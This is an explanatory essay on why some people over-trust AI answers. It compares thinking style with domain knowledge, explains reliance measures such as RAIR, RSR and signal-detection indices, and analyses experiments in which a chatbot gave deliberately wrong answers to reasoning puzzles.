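# Thinking style and domain knowledge as predictors of who over-trusts AI answers

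## What over-trust is and how thinking style and knowledge are measured

Over-trust in AI means accepting an AI system's answers more readily than their accuracy warrants. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers study it because people use chatbots and other AI advisers that are often right but still make enough mistakes that it matters who notices them. Some people notice far more of these mistakes than others, and researchers have two rather different explanations, one based on thinking style and the other on domain knowledge.

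Suppose Ana and Ben ask a chatbot the same physics question. A boat carrying a heavy stone floats on a small pond, and someone throws the stone overboard. The stone sinks. Does the water level rise or fall? The chatbot answers that it rises because the stone now takes up room in the water. Ana accepts this answer, but Ben correctly rejects it. The level falls because the stone pushes aside its own weight in water while it is in the boat, but only its own volume, which is less water, when it is on the bottom.

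One explanation is that Ben has a different cognitive profile, meaning his thinking style and reasoning ability. He may enjoy working things through, habitually question a first answer, or reason better than Ana. If so, he would also have caught the chatbot's mistake on a question about tax law. The other explanation is that Ben has the domain knowledge, here a little physics. In that case Ana, who is an accountant, would have objected instead of Ben if the question had been about tax law.

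### Trust and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" covers both what a person feels about a chatbot and what they do with its answers. Researchers mostly treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review written with autopilots and factory controllers in mind, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures trust by having people rate their agreement with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale, and measures reliance by recording which answers people change.

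Trust makes people more likely to rely on a machine, but it doesn't determine whether they do. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on. Schemmer and colleagues describe a bank customer who doesn't trust the adviser but follows the advice because it still seems the best option. So a survey in which a group reports more trust in AI is not by itself evidence that the group accepts more wrong answers.

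Overreliance is following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI advice when it is right and ending with a wrong answer. Researchers studying overreliance also have to consider under-reliance, because a person who rejects all AI advice never overrelies on it but isn't necessarily a good judge of it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also separates overreliance, a failure of judgment in a particular instance, from overdependence, a lasting pattern of letting AI replace one's own judgment and learning. Either can occur without the other. Ana's mistake about the pond is overreliance whether she uses a chatbot daily or has just tried one for the first time.

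### The unaided baseline

Ana read a wrong answer from the chatbot and then gave a wrong answer herself, but the chatbot may not have misled her. She might well have said "it rises" without reading its answer. To attribute the error to the AI, we need the unaided baseline, which is how often the same person, or a comparable group, answers the same questions correctly without AI.

Final answers alone can give a misleading picture of who over-trusts AI. Suppose 100 novices and 100 experts answer a question alone, and 45 novices and 90 experts get it right. They all then see the same wrong AI answer and try again, and this time 30 novices and 70 experts are right. The novices look far more gullible, with 70 errors against the experts' 30. But 55 of the novices and 10 of the experts were wrong before they saw the AI's answer, so the advice added 15 errors among the novices and 20 among the experts.

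Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, expresses the same comparison in symbols. B⁻ is the share of right answers before advice and CP⁻ is the share after it, both counted only over cases in which the AI is wrong. The change is Δ⁻ = CP⁻ − B⁻, which is −0.15 for the novices above and −0.20 for the experts. Restricting B⁻ to the AI's failures matters because those cases may be harder than the rest. If they are, a person's average score over all the questions would overstate how well they could have done alone on the ones the AI gets wrong.

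Researchers usually get a baseline in one of two ways. Most have each participant answer first, then show the AI's advice and let the participant revise. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 do this. Others use a separate group without AI, as Shaw and Nave (2026) do in one of their experiments on reasoning puzzles. The chatbot in that experiment gives, at random, either the correct solution or a tempting wrong one. People also come up with the wrong solution by themselves, so the results would be hard to interpret without the comparison group.

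Each design has a drawback. The two-step design makes everyone commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. People using a chatbot at home need not do this, and doing it could itself change how participants treat the advice. Using a separate group avoids this problem, but researchers then cannot know what any particular person would have answered alone. Some researchers collect no baseline. Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, gave students programming problems along with a chatbot's suggestions and counted the share of flawed suggestions that each student followed. That count cannot distinguish a student whom the chatbot misled from one who would have made the same mistake anyway.

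A person's first answer is a slightly unreliable baseline, because someone who was guessing may switch by chance when they answer again. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this. Participants choose between two options, state their confidence, discuss the question with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side, and choose again. The paper sets the probability of a chance switch at (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence in their first answer, from 0 to 1. That probability is zero for a person who is certain, 40 per cent at a confidence of 0.2, and 50 per cent for a person with no idea. The paper counts only switching beyond this level as persuasion.

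### Two rates: RAIR and RSR

A person's first answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. Raees and Papangelis compare the different schemes researchers use to label these outcomes. The two that matter most are the traditional scheme, which is based only on the advice and the final answer, and that of Schemmer and colleagues, which also uses the first answer and excludes every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start (dashes in the table).

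| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional scheme | Disagreements only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | – |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | – |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | under-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | overreliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance |
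| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | – |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | – |

Agreements are dropped because they do not show whom the person relied on. If Ana thought "it rises" before she asked the chatbot and still thinks so afterwards, she may have relied on the chatbot or on herself. The traditional scheme counts this as over-reliance either way. That broad definition does no harm as long as an unaided baseline is reported alongside it.

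From the four remaining rows Schemmer and colleagues build two rates, which have since become standard:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person holds firm.

RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal on each. They have to be reported together, since a person who always follows the AI scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and a person who always refuses its advice scores the reverse. Cruder measures don't separate the two. For example, the "switch fraction" that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

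The invented novices and experts also compare differently on RSR. If nobody who was wrong at first switched to the right answer after the bad advice, 30 of the 45 novices who had the right answer kept it, an RSR of 67 per cent, and so did 70 of 90 experts, or 78 per cent. The experts kept a larger share of their right answers but lost more of them, 20 against 15, because they had more to begin with. Neither measure is the one true measure of over-trust, because how much bad advice harms a group and how well a person keeps to a right answer are separate questions. A study of who over-trusts AI can therefore come out either way, depending on which one it measures.

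These rates pose a further problem for studies of knowledge because they can be calculated only from qualifying cases. Liu therefore reports them only for people with at least one such case. Someone who knows a subject very well is seldom wrong at first, so their RAIR may rest on two or three questions, and a beginner's RSR may rest on just as few.

### Measuring cognitive profile

Need for cognition is the most common measure of thinking style in this field. Lins de Holanda Coelho, Hanel and Wolf (2018), in *The Very Efficient Assessment of Need for Cognition*, describe it as a stable tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. It is measured with a questionnaire in which people rate, on a five-point scale, how characteristic of them each statement is. The statements include "I would prefer complex to simple problems" and, scored in reverse, "Thinking is not my idea of fun". The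 scale's developers wrote 45 statements and kept the 34 that best separated university teachers from assembly-line workers. An 18-item version followed, which Lins de Holanda Coelho and colleagues cut to six.

Studies of AI use often shorten the Need for Cognition Scale even further or change its wording. According to Center of Inquiry's guide, *The Need for Cognition Scale*, the questionnaire's reliability and validity depend on using the full 34 or 18 items. Shaw and Nave use a five-item form. Pitts and colleagues also use five items, but theirs are about programming, such as whether students like understanding how code works or exploring different solutions. Students who know a lot about programming have an obvious reason to score high on these items, so a score meant to measure thinking style also reflects some domain knowledge.

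The Cognitive Reflection Test relies on performance rather than self-description. In its best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to find the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first, but then the bat alone would cost $1.10. The answer is five cents. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the test with three such items as a measure of the "ability or disposition" to resist the first response that comes to mind. The score therefore mixes ability with thinking style. A person can fail the bat-and-ball problem because they did not stop to check or because they checked and could not do the sum, and only the first reason is a matter of style. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people work on seven problems of this type with a chatbot's help, so their scores are no longer a clean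 measure of the person.

Fluid intelligence, the ability part of the profile, is the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems. Shaw and Nave measure it with a 13-question, two-minute test from UK Biobank, a large British health study. One question in UK Biobank's *Fluid Intelligence test* is "Bud is to flower as child is to?", with the options grow, develop, improve, adult and old. The answer is "adult". UK Biobank defines the ability as "independent of acquired knowledge". This is only roughly true, since the flower question requires some vocabulary and others require some arithmetic, but nobody needs to have studied a particular subject.

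### Measuring domain knowledge

Researchers have no common scale for domain knowledge. They use whatever measure is available in each setting, and these measures differ in how closely they relate to the question on the participant's screen.

Job title is the easiest measure of domain knowledge to collect, followed by years of experience. Both reflect opportunities to learn, not how much the person learned. A self-rating takes little more effort to collect. Pitts and colleagues have students rate themselves on six statements about programming, such as whether they can read other people's code or explain concepts to others. Jones and colleagues ask for self-rated expertise in physics, logic and probability, the main subjects of their questions. However, they ask at the end of the session, when participants in some of the experiments have already learned which of their answers were wrong. That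 could easily affect how much physics they think they know. A written test of the subject avoids self-flattery, but its questions need to resemble those on which the AI gives advice.

The closest measure of domain knowledge is whether the person answers the same item correctly unaided. Schemmer and colleagues treat a wrong first answer as a sign that the person lacks the domain knowledge to solve the task alone.

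These measures can classify the same person differently. A surgeon with twenty-five years in the job is an expert by title and experience. She may rightly rate her knowledge of medicine highly, yet score lower on a test of current doses than a pharmacist two years out of university. Asked about the dose of a new antibiotic, she may still be right because she prescribed it last week. A researcher who sorts people by profession and one who sorts them by first answers could put her in different groups and reach opposite conclusions about whether knowledge protects people from over-trust.

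Being right unaided is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. With two options, a person who knows nothing is right half the time, and a lucky guesser who then defers to the AI has not abandoned any knowledge. A more serious problem is that a first answer depends on both knowledge and thinking. Most people who say that the ball costs ten cents can subtract but did not stop to do it. Ben may have got the pond right because he remembered Archimedes, or he may have remembered nothing and worked it out on the spot. His first answer would be the same either way, so a right first answer alone is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

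AI literacy, which is knowledge of how AI systems work and where they fail, is distinct from domain knowledge. The scale that Pitts and colleagues use has four items, on basic principles, suitable uses, risks and biases, and writing effective prompts. The word "expertise" tends to obscure the distinction, and Raees and Papangelis discuss skill with AI systems and knowledge of the subject under one heading. But someone who knows that chatbots make things up has reason to be wary of every answer, yet can't tell from that alone whether the water in the pond goes up or down.

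## Why thinking style or knowledge might protect a person

### Stopping to check

The style account comes from dual-process theory, a family of psychological theories that distinguish two kinds of thinking, roughly intuition and reflection. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, call them Type 1 and Type 2 processing. Type 1 processing is automatic. Type 2 processing uses working memory, the limited store that holds information while people use it, and lets them reason about hypothetical situations. In their version of the theory, Type 1 processing quickly produces a default answer, such as "ten cents" in the bat-and-ball problem, and the person gives that answer unless Type 2 processing intervenes.

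On the style account, a chatbot's fluent answer works much like such a default. When Ana reads that the stone now takes up room in the water, it sounds right and nothing prompts her to think further. In *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, Stanovich (2020, first published 2016) points out that people taking an intelligence test know they will have to think hard, whereas the puzzles psychologists use to study bias come with no such warning. Most wrong answers from a chatbot also come without warning and look just like its right ones. Shaw and Nave call adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", though they list low domain knowledge among its likely causes.

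People differ in how able and how inclined they are to override a default answer. According to Thompson (2018), a person has to hold back the first answer, represent the problem in another way and carry out the logic or arithmetic. This takes cognitive capacity and the motivation or disposition to use it. If this is right, people with a high need for cognition should check more of a chatbot's answers whatever the subject, and so catch more of its mistakes.

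This argument is open to doubt. Dual-process theorists were describing answers that arise in a person's own head, and Ana might instead treat a machine's answer as a claim to compare with her own hunch. Checking also doesn't guarantee a right answer. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy that Type 1 processing always causes biases and Type 2 processing always yields correct responses, and someone can think hard about a wrong answer and talk themselves into it. Other theorists, such as Steven Sloman, argue that the two kinds of processing run side by side and compete, so that there is no separate moment when a person either stops to check or doesn't.

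Some evidence also counts against the idea that people get these puzzles wrong because they don't bother to think. If that were the reason, a good working memory should help most when people answer slowly or have been warned that the obvious answers are traps. Rachev, Peycheva and colleagues (2025) tested both predictions in two studies, reported in *Does performance on the cognitive reflection test indicate cognitive miserliness?* The first study gave some support to the prediction about slow answers, but the second gave none, and neither supported the prediction about warnings. People with more working memory did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test overall, so any protection the test predicts may come from ability rather than thinking style.

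### Something to check against

Even if Ana stops to reread the chatbot's explanation, she may find nothing wrong with it and remain as convinced as before. To catch the mistake, she needs to know something that conflicts with it, such as the right answer or the principle that a floating object pushes aside its own weight in water. On the knowledge account, she lacks this knowledge, and a more reflective temperament would not supply it.

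*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) offers some indirect support for the idea that knowledge protects people. In the study, 200 people read short biographies and chose each subject's profession from five options, with suggestions from an AI that was sometimes wrong. A biography counted as harder when fewer unaided participants chose the most popular answer. Participants agreed with wrong suggestions far more often on the harder biographies. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI reduced this agreement on easy biographies but not on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure of the answer "lack a reference" against which to verify the AI.

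However, a biography can be hard for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. One that could describe either a teacher or a professor is hard for everyone, however much they know about universities. Some people would also have made the AI's mistake without seeing its suggestion, and this probably happens more often with hard biographies.

### Two theories that require both

The elaboration likelihood model is a theory of persuasion by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who also devised the Need for Cognition Scale. According to the model, people scrutinise the arguments in a message when they are both motivated and able to. Otherwise they rely on simple cues, such as whether the source is an expert. Need for cognition is one source of motivation, and knowledge of the subject is one source of ability.

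*Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983), a well-known test of the model, gave 160 students a booklet of advertisements, including one for a fictitious disposable razor. Half the students believed that the razor would soon be on sale locally and that they could choose a razor to take home. The others expected a different kind of gift and no local sale. The razor advertisement contained either strong or weak arguments and featured either sports stars or ordinary citizens. Argument quality made more difference to the students who expected to choose a razor, and the celebrities made more difference to the others.

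This supports the model's claim about motivation but doesn't test its claim about ability, because judging an argument about razors takes no special training. An earlier experiment by Petty and Cacioppo, on shampoo, shows how hard it can be to tell a mere cue from evidence. Attractive endorsers were equally persuasive whether or not students had a reason to care, perhaps because the endorsers' hair was itself evidence about the shampoo. A chatbot's confident tone is hard to classify for the same reason. If the chatbot hedges more when it is likely to be wrong, its tone is evidence that a careful reader should use. If it sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong, its tone is only a cue.

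Under the model, people who skip the arguments can still reject the conclusion. Petty and colleagues note that they may do so merely because a position seems too extreme. Similarly, someone who dislikes AI may dismiss a chatbot's answer without thinking about it, so a low need for cognition doesn't necessarily mean high reliance.

Stanovich's account of reasoning errors connects knowledge and reflection more closely. To avoid a tempting wrong answer, a person has to detect that it conflicts with something, override it, and have the "mindware" to do so, meaning the learned facts or procedures needed to work out the right answer. *What makes us think?* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2015) similarly distinguishes failing to detect a conflict from detecting it but failing to override the first answer. Stanovich adds that detection and override both depend on how well the person has learned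 the relevant mindware. The last column of the table, on thinking style, is an inference from his model rather than part of it.

| How well the person has learned the rule | What happens when a wrong answer is tempting | Would a more careful style help? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly or not at all | There is no conflict to detect, and the wrong answer stands | No |
| A little | A conflict is possible, but the person misses it | Yes, if it makes them look again |
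| Moderately | The person notices the conflict but usually fails to override | Yes |
| Well | The person notices the conflict and usually overrides | Slightly, since they mostly succeed already |
| So well that it is automatic | The right answer comes to mind by itself | Hardly, since there is little left to override |

Stanovich developed this account for rules of probability and logic, and applying it to physics or tax law is a natural extension. The account also has to allow for false beliefs. *A Taxonomy of Bias*, a summary of Stanovich's ideas, describes what he calls contaminated mindware, which leads people to act against their interests and resists criticism. The summary cites a survey of a Canadian club of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, in which 44 per cent of members believed in astrology. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer against a false belief may reject a right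 answer or become surer of a wrong one.

The evidence for the model itself is rather weak. Burič (2023), in *Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility*, tested whether people with more automatic mindware are better at detecting conflicts. He gave 196 adults simple reasoning problems with no tempting wrong answer, allowed them only a few seconds, and had them memorise a pattern of dots at the same time. People who still solved the problems had presumably not needed to stop and think. These people did somewhat better on problems with a tempting wrong answer, with correlations of 0.19 for one type of problem and 0.29 for another. Burič measured conflict detection by how much people slowed down or lost confidence, and the same people did better on only one of his measures. He concludes that the results give the model little support. He also suggests that people whose knowledge is fully automatic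 may experience no conflict at all, in which case his measures could not have picked up their advantage.

### Why "which is stronger?" may be the wrong question

If catching a mistake takes both checking the answer and knowing enough to spot the error, the effect of each depends on the other. Suppose careful people check 80 per cent of a chatbot's answers and careless people check 20 per cent. Suppose also that people who know the subject spot 90 per cent of the mistakes in the answers they check, and people who don't know it spot 10 per cent. Among people who know the subject, the careful then catch 72 per cent of all mistakes (0.8 × 0.9) and the careless catch 18 per cent. Among people who don't know it, the careful catch 8 per cent and the careless catch 2 per cent.

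So a careful style helps people who know the subject by 54 percentage points, but people who don't by only 6. A researcher who asked only physicists about the pond would find that style matters a lot, while one who asked only accountants would find that it hardly matters, and both would be right about the people they studied.

The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of people, because it can largely determine whether thinking style or knowledge appears to be the better explanation. Almost everyone can do the subtraction in the bat-and-ball problem, so knowledge can't explain much of the difference between those who solve it and those who don't. Nobody can work out the dose of a new antibiotic by reflection alone, so thinking style can't help much with that question.

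Real cases won't follow this multiplication exactly. Someone with automatic knowledge may spot a mistake without deliberately checking, and a careful person who doesn't know the subject can look the answer up or notice that the chatbot has contradicted itself. We can still ask how much of the difference in over-trust each factor explains among a particular group of people using AI for a particular kind of task. But we have no reason to expect the same answer for medical students checking diagnoses as for shoppers comparing phones.

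### Telling good judgement from general suspicion

The two accounts also differ over what kind of improvement they predict, and the overreliance rate alone can't show this. A person may follow less wrong advice because they have become better at recognising it, or because they now follow less advice of any kind. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, separates these possibilities. Let H be the share of right advice that a person follows, and F the share of wrong advice. Then discrimination, d′, and the criterion, c, are:

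d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent becomes 1.282 and 30 per cent becomes −0.524. The idea is that each piece of advice seems more or less plausible to the person, and they follow it if it seems plausible enough. A d′ of zero means that right and wrong advice seem equally plausible to them, and a higher d′ means they are better at telling the two apart. A negative c means they follow advice readily, and a positive c means they are reluctant to.

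If two people, A and B, both follow 30 per cent of wrong advice, their overreliance is equal. But if A follows 90 per cent of right advice and B follows 60 per cent, only A is good at telling right advice from wrong. A's d′ is 1.282 + 0.524, or about 1.81, while B's is about 0.78. Their c values are about −0.38 and 0.14, respectively. B keeps overreliance as low as A's by rejecting 40 per cent of right advice.

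Now suppose B becomes more suspicious without getting better at judging advice. If d′ stays at 0.78 and B follows only 15 per cent of wrong advice, B will follow only about 40 per cent of right advice. This halves B's overreliance, but if the AI is right 90 times in 100, B follows 18 fewer right answers and only 1.5 fewer wrong ones.

The knowledge account predicts a higher d′ in the subjects a person knows, because knowledge gives them evidence about the particular answer in front of them. The style account's prediction depends on what careful people do when they check an answer. The invented figures below show three cases.

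| Person | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts nearly everything | 95% | 95% | 0 | −1.64 |
| Checks, and knows the subject | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| Checks, doesn't know the subject and becomes wary | 70% | 70% | 0 | −0.52 |

Both people who check have a higher c than the one who accepts nearly everything, but only the checker who knows the subject has a higher d′. If careful people differ from others only in c, their style has made them more suspicious but no better at judging advice. If the style account is right that they catch more mistakes in any subject without simply rejecting more advice, their d′ should be higher in every subject. The elaboration likelihood model and Stanovich's account both imply that it will be higher mainly where they have some relevant knowledge.

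However, a change in c doesn't necessarily reflect thinking style. Experts may be less willing to take any advice because they are confident in their own answers, while novices may defer because they feel they have no better basis for an answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude from a review of several earlier studies that people tend to rely on AI more when they find a decision difficult. Knowledge could therefore raise both c and d′.

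### Is the knowledge account true by definition?

A person can get a high d′ by knowing the answers, without judging the AI's advice. Someone who never looks at the advice but answers 80 per cent of two-option questions correctly will match right advice 80 per cent of the time and wrong advice 20 per cent of the time, which gives a d′ of about 1.68.

A critic could make the same complaint about the whole knowledge account. If "knowledge" means already having the right answer, then it is nearly a tautology that knowledgeable people don't accept wrong answers. Researchers come close to this tautology when they treat a right first answer as proof of knowledge and then report that people with knowledge make fewer final errors.

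Knowing a field might help a person catch a wrong answer even when they don't know the right one. An accountant may never have seen the tax rule that a chatbot gets wrong, yet still notice that the result would tax a small firm more heavily than a large one, and look into it. It is an open question whether people who do well on a general test of tax law also catch mistakes about rules they have never seen. They might even do worse than beginners if their general knowledge made them overconfident.

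A person can also have the right answer and give it up, as 20 of the invented experts did after seeing bad advice. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, when the AI was wrong, participants were less accurate than people without AI even on the easiest biographies, which surprised the researchers. Participants saw the AI's suggestion before deciding anything, so the result doesn't show that particular people dropped answers they already had. But it does suggest that being able to answer a question unaided is not enough to protect someone from a wrong suggestion, as it would be if the knowledge account were a tautology.

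The objection still applies to some measures of knowledge. A test that closely matches the question the AI is answering will predict who resists its mistake better than a separate test of the field, but it will explain less about why they resist. The thinking-style account has a similar problem when researchers measure reflectiveness with the Cognitive Reflection Test and then have a chatbot give wrong answers to the same kind of puzzle. A person who tends to give the intuitive wrong answer, such as "ten cents" in the bat-and-ball problem, will do badly on both, and the correlation between the two scores may reflect little more than that.

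## Experiments that measure thinking style

Shaw and Nave provide the most direct evidence that thinking style affects who accepts wrong AI answers. They gave people puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, let them consult a chatbot, and compared their answers with their scores for need for cognition, fluid intelligence and trust in AI. But such puzzles make it hard to tell a person who questions the chatbot from one who is good at puzzles.

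### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

Participants answered seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, reworded to be less familiar to people who had seen the originals. Those with access to the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, saw it in a window beside each problem and could ask it anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation either way. The answer it gave was chosen at random for each problem, so correct and wrong advice came with equally hard problems on average.

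Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, of whom 121 worked without the chatbot and 238 with it.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant consults the chatbot | 54.4% | 52.8% | – |
| Participant who consults follows the advice | 92.7% | 79.8% | – |
| Final answer is correct (all problems) | 71.0% | 31.5% | 45.8% |

People opened the chat on about half the problems, and when they did, they usually gave the chatbot's answer. People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it. Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not reliably less confident.

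People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong gave its answer 79.8 per cent of the time, but many would have given the same answer without it. People working alone got 54.2 per cent of the problems wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the one that tempts people anyway. Compared with working alone, wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all the problems, including those on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot affected only people who opened it, the whole loss came from the 52.8 per cent of cases in which they did, a drop of about 27 points in those cases (14.3 ÷ 0.528). So for every 100 people who consulted a wrong chatbot, about 80 gave its answer, but the net loss was only about 27 right answers.

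The two follow rates also show how well people told right advice from wrong:

d′ = z(0.927) − z(0.798) = 1.454 − 0.834 ≈ 0.62

c = −½(1.454 + 0.834) ≈ −1.14

The strongly negative c means that people followed advice very readily. The d′ is low, but people could have scored lower by ignoring the chatbot. A person who ignored it and was right 45.8 per cent of the time would agree with right advice in 45.8 per cent of cases and with wrong advice in up to 54.2 per cent, for a d′ as low as −0.21. People who consulted the chatbot apparently did somewhat better than that, perhaps because a correct explanation helped them see the solution. Both figures pool all the participants' responses and cover only the problems on which people chose to consult the chatbot.

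Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender and contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking. The distinction depends on whether the person keeps thinking, but the evidence is mostly about which answer they gave, so someone who worked through the chatbot's wrong explanation line by line and found it convincing would count as having surrendered.

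Study 2 had 485 participants, most of them online. They could use the chatbot on every problem except one, which was randomly placed and served as a baseline. About half had only 30 seconds per problem, and this limit reduced accuracy on the baseline problem from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. The style account predicts that hurried people will also be worse at spotting bad advice. They followed 67.4 per cent of right advice and 72.3 per cent of wrong advice, a d′ of about −0.14. People with unlimited time followed 80.3 and 74.6 per cent, a d′ of about 0.19. The difference between the two groups was in the predicted direction but was not statistically reliable. Shaw and Nave also marked an answer wrong if time ran out, which may have lowered the hurried group's figure for right advice.

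Even the unhurried participants in Study 2 were much worse at telling right advice from wrong than those in Study 1, with a d′ of 0.19 against 0.62. The two groups faced nearly the same task, so neither number reliably measures how well people in general judge a chatbot.

### Who followed the wrong advice

Shaw and Nave use odds ratios to report how people's scores relate to their behaviour. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Here an odds ratio is the number by which the odds are multiplied when a score rises by one standard deviation, which is roughly the difference between an average person and one who outscores 84 per cent of people. An odds ratio of 2 would raise a 50 per cent chance to 67 per cent, and one of 0.5 would lower it to 33 per cent. An asterisk marks a result that is not statistically reliable.

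| | Trust in AI | Need for cognition | Fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: consults the chatbot | 1.64 | 0.65 | 0.70* |
| Study 1: follows wrong advice once consulted | 3.47 | 0.74* | 0.23 |
| Study 1: answers correctly when the chatbot is wrong | 0.36 | 1.86 | 1.96 |
| Pooled: gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice | 2.81 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Pooled: follows wrong advice rather than correcting it | 4.36 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

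The last two rows come from an analysis that pools all the experiments, with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. It also includes a small online repeat of Study 1 and a third study, in which some participants received payment and feedback for each answer.

The results for need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, seem to conflict. In Study 1, people high in this trait consulted the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong, but once they had consulted it, they were not reliably less likely to follow its wrong advice. Study 2 also found no reliable link between the trait and following wrong advice (p = 0.16). In the pooled analysis, however, the trait was associated with less than half the odds of surrender.

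This is partly because Study 1 is imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval for following wrong advice runs from 0.36 to 1.51, which includes the pooled value of 0.46, so its result is compatible with a strong protective effect or none. Study 2's result combines following right advice with following wrong advice. Someone who became better at judging the advice would follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong, and the two changes could cancel out.

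In the pooled analysis, when people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, 73.2 per cent of their answers followed it, 19.7 per cent rejected it and were correct, and 7.1 per cent rejected it but were wrong in a different way. The odds ratio of 0.46 compares the first two groups, so an answer counted as resisting the chatbot only if it was also correct. If people with a high need for cognition are better at solving these problems, they will do better on this measure even if they are no more suspicious of the chatbot than anyone else.

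The gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice is also hard to interpret because it includes problems on which people never opened the chat. Suppose Ana and Ben are identical except that Ana consults the chatbot on 60 per cent of problems and Ben on 40 per cent. When they consult it, both answer correctly 93 per cent of the time if it is right and 20 per cent of the time if it is wrong. Ana's accuracy will then differ by about 44 points between right and wrong advice, and Ben's by about 29. Ben looks much more resistant to wrong advice, although he judges advice no better than Ana does and misses more of the chatbot's right answers.

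The clearest effect of need for cognition in Study 1 is therefore on whether people consult the chatbot at all. This effect was weaker in Study 2, where the regression showed only a trend (p = 0.10). Shaw and Nave also report a highly significant difference in Study 2: people who consulted the chatbot at least twice had an average need-for-cognition score of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the rest. But that test has about 2,400 degrees of freedom in a study of 485 people, so they seem to have counted each person several times, which makes a difference look more certain than it is.

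The results for fluid intelligence are equally mixed. In Study 1, people with higher fluid intelligence had much lower odds of following wrong advice (odds ratio 0.23). In Study 2, fluid intelligence was unrelated to how often people consulted the chatbot or followed its advice in general. This is roughly what one would expect if intelligence helped people recognise bad answers but did not make them more suspicious of the chatbot.

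### Trust as a rival predictor

Trust in AI predicts surrender better than need for cognition does in both pooled comparisons. In Study 2, people who trusted AI more also consulted the chatbot more and followed it more. Trust in AI is distinct from a low need for cognition. The correlations among the personal measures in Study 1 were all small, between −0.19 and 0.18, so a person can enjoy hard thinking and still trust chatbots.

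The correlation doesn't establish that trust explains why people followed the chatbot, because participants answered the three trust questions after the puzzles. Nobody told participants in Study 1 which of their answers were wrong, so a person who had accepted several wrong answers could still finish the session pleased with the chatbot and report trusting it. Some of the correlation may therefore exist because following the chatbot increased trust.

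Trust also explains less than a large odds ratio suggests. If Ana accepts a chatbot's answers because she trusts it, we still want to know why she trusts it more than Ben does. She may know less about the subject or about where chatbots fail, or she may have had good experiences with them. Knowledge or thinking style could affect whether people accept answers by changing how much they trust the chatbot, or trust could have causes of its own. We can't tell which from an experiment that only measures trust.

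### When the relevant knowledge is reasoning skill

A more basic problem with these experiments is that the knowledge needed to solve the puzzles is itself skill at reasoning. Nearly everyone can do the arithmetic in the bat-and-ball problem, but not everyone has learned to set up such a problem or to expect a trap in it. Rewording a puzzle makes it harder to recognise, but someone who has seen many trick questions will still know to look for the trick.

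Suppose that Ana solves 30 per cent of such puzzles unaided and Ben solves 60 per cent, and that both give the tempting answer whenever they fail. Both work out every puzzle before opening the chat, and both reject the chatbot's answer whenever it differs from their own. Ana will follow 70 per cent of its wrong advice and Ben 40 per cent. Ana therefore appears to surrender far more often, even though she puts in as much effort as Ben and checks as many answers.

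This matters most for fluid intelligence, because both the test of it and the main task consist of short verbal and numerical problems. Need for cognition is measured by a questionnaire about what people enjoy, so its link with the results is less circular. But people tend to enjoy what they are good at, and those who enjoy puzzles have probably practised them more. Skill can also explain why they consult the chatbot less, since a person who can already see the answer has no need to ask.

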